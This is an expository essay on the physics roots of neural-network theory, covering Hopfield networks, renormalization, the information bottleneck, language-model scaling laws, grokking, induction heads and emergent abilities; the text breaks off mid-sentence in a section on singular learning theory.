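Each neuron in Hopfield's 1982 model is either on (+1) or off (−1) and connects to every other neuron. A connection's weight is positive if the two neurons tend to be in the same state and negative if they tend to differ. Neurons update one at a time. Each multiplies the states of the others by the connecting weights, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total as its new state. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) points out that the model has exactly the form of a spin glass, a disordered magnet whose mathematics physicists later applied to the minority game.

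As in a magnet, every state of the network has an energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Here sᵢ is the state of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight with which neuron j influences it, and the sum covers every pair of neurons in both orders. E falls whenever a neuron switches to match the sign of its total weighted input. E cannot fall forever, so the network must eventually stop changing.

This works only if each connection has the same weight in both directions. Suppose neuron A copies neuron B, but B takes the opposite state to A. The two will keep switching in turn forever, so no quantity can fall at every switch. Forces between atoms have this symmetry, but connections in the brain do not. Hopfield argued that some asymmetry would act like heat, disturbing the network without erasing its memories.

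The states the network settles into can serve as memories. To store a pattern, Hopfield increased the weight between every two neurons that have the same state in the pattern and reduced the weight between every two that differ. Suppose a network of 100 neurons has stored one pattern and starts with 20 neurons in the wrong state. The 80 correct neurons outweigh the 20 wrong ones in every neuron's total, so each total has the right sign and the network recovers the whole pattern. The network can therefore retrieve an item from a fragment of its content, without the address an ordinary computer uses.

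Storing more patterns makes each one harder to recall. If the correct pattern contributes 1 to a neuron's total, P random patterns in a network of N neurons add noise with a standard deviation of about √(P/N). Hopfield's simulations suggested that recall becomes unreliable at about 0.15 patterns per neuron. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used spin-glass theory to calculate a limit of about 0.138, so 1,000 neurons can store about 138 patterns. At that limit the noise has a standard deviation of 0.37, and only about one neuron in 280 would get the wrong sign at first, but each error disturbs other neurons. Just below the limit the errors level off at about 1.6% of neurons, and just above it they multiply until recall fails. This is a phase transition, and its order parameter is the overlap between the recalled pattern and the stored one.

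### Why engineers made little use of it

Elizabeth Gardner calculated in 1988 that the best possible weights could store two random patterns per neuron, about 14 times as many as Hopfield's rule could. The engineer Thomas Cover had used geometry to find the equivalent limit for a single artificial neuron in 1965. Gardner's method was more general, and physicists later used it to calculate how many examples simple networks need to learn a rule.

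Geoffrey Hinton, who was not a physicist, and Terrence Sejnowski, who had been Hopfield's doctoral student, extended Hopfield's network into the Boltzmann machine. They added "hidden" neurons and random switching that sometimes moves the network to a higher energy. The Boltzmann machine could learn from examples, but according to Physics Today it was too slow for most practical uses. Engineers instead adopted backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate the slopes for gradient descent. In the 2000s Hinton used a restricted Boltzmann machine, with connections only between hidden and visible neurons, to give deep networks good starting weights. Within a few years, faster computers had made this step unnecessary. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

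In *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* (2020), the physicist Zdeborová explained why the early work does not amount to a theory of deep learning. That work dealt with unstructured data and networks of at most two layers, and it did not solve the equations of learning by gradient descent. The last point has at least one partial exception, since in 1995 David Saad and Sara Solla reduced gradient descent in a two-layer network to a few equations. But their inputs were also random, unlike pictures and sentences.

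Physicists also used spin glasses to argue that training rarely gets stuck at a high loss, a claim Ganguli makes. Huang and Deng caution in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) that nobody has verified the argument's assumptions, such as independence between variables, for networks used in practice.

In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that one update of a modified Hopfield network is the same calculation as attention, the step in which a language model draws on earlier words. But engineers had invented attention years before, without using Hopfield's theory.

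### Renormalization and deep networks

Renormalization removes detail in steps. In a long row of Ising arrows where neighbours have a correlation of 0.8, arrows two places apart have a correlation of 0.8², or 0.64. If we delete every second arrow, the rest form the same kind of row with a neighbour correlation of 0.64, and two more steps give 0.41 and 0.17. The row looks more disordered each time, as if it were getting hotter. A two-dimensional magnet, unlike a row, has a critical temperature. The steps lead towards complete disorder above that temperature and towards complete order below it. The magnet looks the same after every step only at the critical temperature.

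A deep network also processes its input in steps and may discard detail as it goes. In *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014), Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab tried to make this resemblance exact. They were two of the three physicists who had shown how easily a hidden influence produces Zipf's law. They used a version of renormalization by Leo Kadanoff, in which a function T links the original arrows v to a smaller set of new arrows h. If the original arrows have energy H(v), the new ones have energy H′(h), given by

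e^(−H′(h)) = Σ e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

where the sum is over all arrangements of v. A restricted Boltzmann machine gives each combination of visible and hidden neurons an energy E(v,h). If we choose T(v,h) = H(v) − E(v,h), the formula gives exactly the machine's own energy for its hidden neurons. Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack of these machines on a simulated magnet of 1,600 arrows, with layers of 400, 100 and 25 hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron came to depend on a compact patch of the magnet, much like the blocks that physicists average over.

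However, the paper's definition of T makes the mapping exact for any restricted Boltzmann machine, including an untrained one. Nothing in the mapping makes the hidden neurons keep large-scale behaviour and drop the rest, which is the purpose of renormalization. The patches are also weak evidence, because nearby arrows are the most strongly correlated and any efficient summary would group them.

In 2016 Henry Lin and Max Tegmark claimed to have a counterexample to Schwab and Mehta's mapping between renormalization and deep learning. Schwab and Mehta replied that the example was compatible with their result and that Lin and Tegmark had misunderstood Kadanoff's procedure. Their reply defended the mathematics but left open whether trained networks do what physicists mean by renormalization.

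In 2018, Satoshi Iso, Shotaro Shiba and Sumito Yokoo tested whether a neural network performs renormalization. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on arrangements of spins in Ising magnets at many temperatures, then repeatedly passed arrangements through it and measured the temperature each output resembled. The temperature moved towards the critical point, whereas renormalization would have moved it away.

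In the same year, Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel instead trained networks to keep whatever information a patch contains about distant parts of the system. These networks found the standard blocks for the Ising model, and the physicists could calculate a critical exponent from the result. So a network can carry out renormalization when trained to do so, but Mehta and Schwab had hoped that ordinary training would be enough. Physicists have since suggested other uses for renormalization in interpretability.

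### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, who trained as a physicist, developed a different theory of what networks discard. In 1999 he, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek asked how to summarise an input X so that the summary T still predicts a label Y. Their answer was to minimise

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how much prediction matters compared with brevity. They called the method the information bottleneck.

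In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby claimed that deep networks discard information about their input during training. They used a small network with 12 binary inputs, which allow 4,096 combinations. To estimate information, they sorted each neuron's activation into one of 30 intervals. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In a much longer compression phase, the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that compression helps networks handle new inputs, and attributed it to the randomness of training on small batches of examples.

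Andrew Saxe and six colleagues tested each part of this claim in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). The 2017 network used tanh, an activation function whose output levels off at −1 and +1. With ReLU, which has no upper limit, the compression phase usually disappeared. Networks still compressed when each training step used all the data, which removes the randomness. Some networks handled new inputs well without compressing.

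A single neuron shows how tanh can produce apparent compression. Suppose its input x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we sort its output tanh(wx) into 30 equal intervals. With a weight w of 1, the outputs fall in most of the intervals, and knowing the interval gives about 4.5 bits of information about x. If training raises w to 100, about 98% of the outputs fall in the two end intervals, and knowing the interval gives only about 1.2 bits. But tanh(100x) is still different for every x, so the neuron has lost no information, and the measured drop comes from sorting its outputs into intervals.

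Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied that Saxe and his colleagues had estimated the information badly, and that ReLU networks also compress when measured properly. Later work partly supported them. In 2019 Ivan Chelombiev, Conor Houghton and Cian O'Donnell adapted the intervals to each network's range of activations and found compression in networks that didn't use tanh. However, the amount varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better performance on new inputs.

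Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the measurement problem by adding noise inside the network, which makes the true information finite. They found that the apparent compression reflects clustering, in which the network's representations of inputs with the same label move close together. Training causes this clustering in many networks, but that is a much weaker claim than that training has a universal second phase driven by randomness.

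### The scaling laws of 2020

Scaling laws relate a network's performance to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it, without describing what happens inside it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with as few as 768 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and as many as 1.5 billion, and measured their loss. The loss per token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so an average loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. They found that loss follows a power law in each of the three quantities when the other two are ample.

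| Limiting quantity | Law | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076 | about 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095 | about 1,500-fold |
| Computation, C | L = (3.1 × 10⁸/C)^0.050 | about a million-fold |

C is measured in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The shape of the network hardly mattered. With the same number of parameters, a network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

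Kaplan and McCandlish had trained as theoretical physicists, and their paper compares its laws to the ideal gas law, which leaves out the individual molecules. They and their coauthors hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" behind this "thermodynamics". They also calculated that their laws had to fail beyond a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, because the law for computation would then predict a lower loss than the law for data allows.

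A fixed amount of computation has to be divided between model size and training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total computation, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a fixed C, a larger model must therefore train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. Companies followed this advice when they trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each.

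### The Chinchilla revision

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated in three ways how the best model size grows as a power of computation, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Model size and data should therefore grow in about equal proportion. With 100 times more computation, this rule gives a very different model size from the rule of Kaplan and colleagues (2020).

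| | Kaplan's rule | Hoffmann's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in parameters | 100^0.73, or 29-fold | 100^0.50, or 10-fold |
| Growth in training tokens | 100^0.27, or 3.5-fold | 100^0.50, or 10-fold |
| A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens becomes | 29 billion parameters, 69 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens |

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, 70 billion, and was trained on more than four times as much data, 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

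Their third method shows why. It fits the loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the part that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The original fit had a flaw. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed the data from the published graphs and found that the stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, list the corrected values as E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and we can use them to compare the two models.

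| | Unavoidable loss | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher was large enough but was trained on too little text. The formula also shows how to divide computation between model size N and training data D. Minimising the loss L for a fixed product of N and D makes the best N grow as C^(β/(α+β)), where C is the total computation. The original values of α and β give an exponent of 0.46, and the corrected ones give 0.51, which agrees better with the other two methods.

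### Why the two rules differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent. Engineers usually reduce it towards the end of training, but Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every model, so shorter runs stopped before the reduction. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) showed in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that this explanation was mostly wrong. They reproduced the earlier set-up and changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs.

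| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Growth in model for 100 times more computation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's original | 0.84 | 47-fold |
| Also count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 | 26-fold |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 16-fold |
| Also fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 14-fold |
| Instead keep the rate constant after warm-up, and tune training for each size | 0.50 | 10-fold |

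The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's group measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to correct for training small models on batches that were too large. The warm-up is a period of small steps at the start of training. For the smallest models, it was longer than the best length for the whole run, so they needed extra data to get past it.

Pearce and Song found that the way Kaplan's group counted parameters could explain most of the gap. The group had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. These are a small share of the total in a large model, but about half of it in a model with ten million other parameters. When Pearce and Song left the embeddings out of Hoffmann's formula and fitted a power law over Kaplan's range of model sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Across five tiny models they trained themselves, the exponent was 0.49 with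 all the parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings.

The two explanations give different weight to how parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings because doing so made the trends "significantly cleaner". In both explanations, though, the 0.73 exponent results from studying small models. Over that range the true relation is a curve, and a straight line fitted to part of it has the wrong slope at larger sizes, as happened with Kleiber's law in mammals.

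Hoffmann's rule has limits too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that his ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Companies often train smaller models for much longer because they are cheaper to run. *Skaling* (2026) revises Hoffmann's formula by combining it with the link between size and data that Kaplan's group had used. On one large collection of models, this reduced the error in predictions for larger models by about two-thirds, though it made little difference to the furthest extrapolations.

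### Where the power laws might come from

Simon and colleagues write that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes one popular idea, that the power laws are already in the data. Word frequencies, for example, follow Zipf's law. If a model learns common things before rare ones, its loss falls as a power law whose exponent depends on how quickly the frequencies fall.

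Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that the cause is superposition. They adapted the toy model of Elhage and colleagues so that they could vary superposition independently of the data. With little superposition, a network of m dimensions stores about m of the most common features and drops the rest, so the loss depends on how common the dropped features are. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5, doubling m reduces the loss by 29%. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

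With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. When n features share m dimensions, the average squared overlap can be no smaller than

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

For the pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, the formula gives 0.375, exactly the average of the squares of its overlaps, 0.31 and −0.81. When n is much larger than m, the formula is close to 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the interference for a wide range of feature frequencies.

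The theory predicts that the part of the loss that depends on width falls as m^(−1). Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in four families of open models and inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for Hoffmann's models. Both are close to 1 but about two standard errors below it. Sato and Kanazawa showed that the method itself caused the shortfall for Tokyo, but nobody has shown this for these models. Wider models are also usually deeper, so the measurements cannot separate the effects of width and depth.

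Liu and colleagues studied the directions that represent output tokens. In a model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions, those directions must overlap. Cammarata's doubts about superposition concern individual neurons, so they do not count against this theory.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, went further and proposed that current language models form a universality class. In their formula, one part of the loss falls as 1/width, another as 1/depth, and a third as training time to the power −1/3. The data and the design of the network change the coefficients but not the exponents. The number of parameters, N, grows as width² × depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3). Size and data then have the same exponent, 1/3, which leads to Hoffmann's rule of equal growth. The corrected exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are close to this value.

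The third part comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. When one token is much more likely than the others, softmax makes the slopes of the loss very small, which slows learning. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that in toy models a single softmax layer with peaked outputs is enough to give an exponent of 1/3. But Liu and Gore mostly fitted their formula with the exponents fixed in advance and left out models with too little training. The good fits therefore give the hypothesis only moderate support, and Liu and Gore accept that it needs more testing.

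*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival theory that derives the exponent from the text. Words far apart are only weakly correlated. If the correlation at a distance of n tokens falls as n^(−β), and the sampling noise in P tokens of training text falls as P^(−1/2), a model can detect correlations only up to a distance that grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, also approaches its minimum as n^(−γ), the avoidable loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). For example, if β were 1 and γ were 0.3, 100 times more text would let a model use context ten times as long and would halve its avoidable loss.

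Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ for a collection of simple stories and for Wikipedia articles, then trained models on varying amounts of each. The predicted exponents matched the measured ones, with no parameters left to adjust. They had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks, because direct counting would need far too much text, but networks of three designs gave consistent values.

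In this theory the data exponent depends on the text, while Liu and Gore expect the same exponent for nearly all text. The two theories do not yet contradict each other directly, because Cagnetta's models could train on a limited text until they stopped improving, whereas Liu and Gore's formula describes models that see each token once. A good test would be to train the same model on texts with very different β and γ, in a single pass through each. Cagnetta and colleagues mention experiments that already count against the view that power laws must come from the data. In those experiments, models were trained on random walks, which have no explicit power law, and their loss still followed one.

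### From loss to abilities

Scaling laws have accurately predicted results in advance, which the crash forecasts in finance failed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that, shortly after training began, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. The company also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems fairly well, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

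Particular abilities are harder to predict than the loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned of this in 2020, borrowing the phrase "more is different" from the physicist Philip Anderson. The loss is an average over all tokens. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to almost zero, the average falls by only 0.0005. Some abilities have also seemed to appear suddenly as models grow.

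*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) collected published attempts to predict performance on particular tasks. Performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and small changes to the experiment, such as using a different text to measure the loss, could change the trend completely.

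## Sudden changes in training, 2022 to 2026

Researchers often describe abilities that appear suddenly, whether in larger models or partway through training, as phase transitions. In physics, a sudden change counts as a phase transition only if it has a threshold and becomes sharper in larger systems. Theorists can derive a threshold for some of the sudden changes in neural networks, while others come mostly from how researchers score the results.

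### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic-like operations with some of the entries hidden. A network could get every training example right while doing no better than chance on the hidden entries, then get those right too after much more training. They called this delayed generalisation grokking, and found that networks with fewer examples needed more training to reach it.

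Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, a group of physicists at MIT, soon proposed an explanation in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022). They built an effective theory, which is physicists' term for a simple description that leaves out most of the underlying detail. Their toy network adds two digits from 0 to 9. It gives each digit a position, adds the two positions, and passes the total to a decoder, which turns it into an answer. If the network learns both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 from its training examples, and the decoder never gives the same answer for two different totals, then the positions of 6 and 8 must add up to the same total as those of 5 and 9. Each such match gives an equation, and enough equations force the ten positions into an evenly spaced line. Once the positions are evenly spaced, a network that has learned 6 + 8 will also get 5 + 9 right, even if 5 + 9 was not among its training examples.

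We can estimate the threshold by counting. Placing ten numbers on a line involves two choices that don't affect the answers, the starting point and the spacing, so eight independent equations fix the rest. There are 55 different sums, if 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 count as one, and a random 40% of them (22 sums) supply about eight independent equations on average. Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability of an evenly spaced line rises steeply at about 40%, and the networks they trained changed at about the same fraction. The threshold explains why networks do badly with less data. They have too few equations to fix the positions, so many arrangements fit the training examples equally well, and most of those arrangements give wrong answers to new sums. The theory also predicted that more data would shorten the wait before networks got new sums right, though it was only roughly right about the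 number of training steps.

Liu and colleagues then varied the decoder's learning rate and its weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They sorted the results into four phases. In the table, "yes" means more than 90% accuracy within 100,000 steps.

| Phase | Learns the training examples | Gets new examples right | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
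| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

The 1,000-step line between comprehension and grokking is a convention, since nothing special happens at that point. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses a different criterion and counts a run as grokking if accuracy on new examples is still below 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%. The diagram is a useful map of training settings, but it differs from a physicist's phase diagram, where the material itself changes at each line.

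Liu and colleagues suspected that grokking results from badly chosen settings. In their experiments, randomly switching off many neurons during training removed the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) showed that grokking does not require a neural network by finding it in linear regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics.

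### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks computes. The network was a small transformer, the design behind current language models, and it learned to add modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Modular addition is like adding hours on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12.

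The network does the same on circles with 113 positions. It turns the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and treats b the same way. Its middle layers then combine them using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

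With a single value of k, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong one 0.998, too close for a reliable choice. The network Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one only 2.6, because no wrong answer scores close to 1 on all five.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing nearly everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hurting performance. Other training settings can produce different circuits, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes, but the evidence for this network is unusually complete.

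Knowing the algorithm let them look for it earlier in training. They measured the network's loss when it could use only the five frequencies, and its loss on training examples when those five were removed. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples. From then until pass 9,400, its loss on new pairs stayed high, but the two measures showed the circuit forming gradually as the network relied increasingly on rotation. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers and the loss on new pairs suddenly dropped.

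Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking is not really a sudden shift. They are right that the mechanism develops gradually, but gradual change over time does not rule out a phase transition. Water cooled below 0 °C can stay liquid for hours before it freezes, and the ice then takes time to grow, yet the freezing point is still a sharp threshold in temperature. To test whether grokking has a threshold, researchers need to vary something other than time.

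In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Vikrant Varma and colleagues argued that memorising more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. At some critical size of training set, the two should need equally large weights. If a network that has already grokked continues training on a set below that size, weight decay should favour memorising, and the network should lose its ability to generalise. They observed this effect, which nobody had reported before, and called it "ungrokking".

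### Grokking as a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, expressed the idea of a threshold mathematically. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the threshold is the point at which two distinct states become equally favourable. Zohar Ringel is one of the physicists who had earlier trained networks to carry out renormalization.

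The order parameter, Φ, measures how closely one neuron's weights line up with the feature the network has to learn. The probability of each value is proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)), where d is the number of inputs and S is a curve given by the theory. At first S has a single valley at Φ = 0, where the neuron has learned nothing about the feature. With more data or less noise in training, a second valley forms near Φ = 1 and deepens until it is as low as the first. When the bottom of the second valley is still higher by 0.05, a neuron with 150 inputs is about 1,800 times less likely to be there than at the bottom of the first. With 1,500 inputs the factor is about 10³², so the neurons switch over a much narrower range of conditions. Just past the threshold, some neurons have switched and others have not, like droplets forming in a vapour.

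Rubin and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on a target with an easy linear part and a harder cubic part. The networks began to learn the cubic part near the predicted noise level, and the change was sharper in larger networks. The smallest networks learned it from 3,000 examples, whereas the standard theory of infinitely wide networks predicts that about 500,000 are needed.

This is much better evidence of a phase transition than a steep training curve, but it does not explain the delay in grokking. The theory describes networks that have finished training, and one of its approximations removes the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites the theory as the strongest justification for calling sudden changes in training phase transitions. It includes training time among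 the variables that drive the switch, but Rubin and colleagues' variables are the amount of data, the noise and the width of the network. Huang and Deng write that networks begin to learn features at a sharp threshold in some models but not in others.

### Induction heads

A language model gets better at predicting a text as it reads more of it, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced much of this ability to a circuit of two attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The first head marks each token with the token that came before it. The second, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley", the circuit makes "Dursley" a more probable prediction the next time "Mrs"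 appears.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically assigns the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it assigns the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve has a visible bump there. The model also got worse at some predictions, such as "Mrs Potter" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point.

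Two changes that occur together may have a common cause, just as a hidden influence can make neurons look critical when they are not. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the models to test whether induction heads caused the jump in in-context learning. One-layer models cannot normally form induction heads, and they never showed the jump. When the researchers changed the design so that a head could look at a token and the one before it together, one-layer models improved as well, and deeper models improved earlier than before. Removing induction heads from small models that had only attention layers eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models was only correlational, and some of it came from as few as 15 snapshots of training.

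"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) called the sudden improvement in models' in-context learning a "phase change", perhaps by analogy with ice melting. The circuit behind this ability explains more than the analogy does. It consists of two attention heads, and neither is much use without the other, which may be why the ability arrives abruptly. The analogy would add to this explanation if it predicted when the change happens, or how its sharpness depends on the size of the model.

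### The phase diagram of superposition

Elhage and colleagues drew a phase diagram for a version of their toy model with two features and only one dimension to store them in. The network can store just the first feature, just the second, or both in opposite directions, which is superposition. To work out which is best, suppose each feature is present with probability p, at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that squared errors on the second feature count I times as much as those on the first.

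| Strategy | Loss |
|---|---|
| Store the first feature and guess the average of the second | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Store the second feature and guess the average of the first | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Store both in opposite directions | p²(1 + I)/6 |

Representing two features in opposite directions causes errors only when both are present, so the resulting loss depends on p², where p is the probability that each feature is present. If the features matter equally, superposition is better whenever each is present less than 4/7 (about 57%) of the time. If each is present 10% of the time, superposition is better even when one feature matters 17 times as much as the other.

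Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of importance and rarity, and found the same abrupt boundaries as in their calculated diagram. The lowest possible loss switches from one formula to another where the two cross, so its slope jumps, which makes the change first-order. But two curves can cross in a system of any size, and this one has a single dimension. Comparing the losses of the strategies is enough to explain why a network switches between them, and the explanation doesn't involve collective behaviour.

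Larger toy models had more phases. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, and the network tended to jump from one arrangement to another as the features became rarer. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably peculiar to the toy model.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By their definition, nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jump in performance often comes from the researcher's choice of measure.

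Suppose a task requires ten tokens and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the model's chance of success is its per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Success on all ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Steady progress from 0.5 to 0.7 would be almost invisible in the right-hand column, while progress from 0.8 to 0.95 would look like a breakthrough. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers scored addition by correct digits instead of whole answers, they found that the ability grew gradually with model size. They also made ordinary image networks appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough measure.

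The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer, but the argument removes the mystery, because a researcher who tracks accuracy per token can see the improvement coming. The argument does not cover every case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that tasks such as modular arithmetic and converting words to phonetic symbols show discontinuities that remain when the measure is changed. Grokking is another exception. The answer to a modular sum is a single token, so errors cannot compound, and the loss on new examples, a continuous measure, also drops suddenly.

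*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) suggests changing the control variable instead of the measure. It plots scores on two large multiple-choice exams against the model's loss on ordinary text. Scores stay near chance until the loss falls below a certain value and then improve, even when the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This is evidence of a threshold, but a threshold can occur without a phase transition. For example, a student who cannot yet read the questions will score at chance, then improve steadily after learning to read.

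### Complexity and stages of training

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a reason for learning to happen in stages. It applies to an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data. For n examples, the learner favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n

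where L is the loss in that region and λ, the learning coefficient, measures its complexity. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a λ that is 10 higher. The two free energies are equal when 0.01n = 10 ln n, which is at about 9,100 examples. With fewer, the learner prefers the simpler solution. With more, it switches to the accurate one, in what amounts to a first-order transition with the amount of data as its control variable.

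The coefficient λ depends on how precisely the weights have to be set. If the loss near its minimum is w², keeping it below ε requires w to be within √ε of zero, so the range of good weights shrinks as ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range shrinks only as ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. In an ordinary statistical model λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it is usually much smaller, because many changes to the weights have almost no effect on the loss.

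Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed estimating it by sampling. Their method starts from the trained weights and lets them wander at random, with a pull towards lower loss and another back towards the starting point. The estimate is

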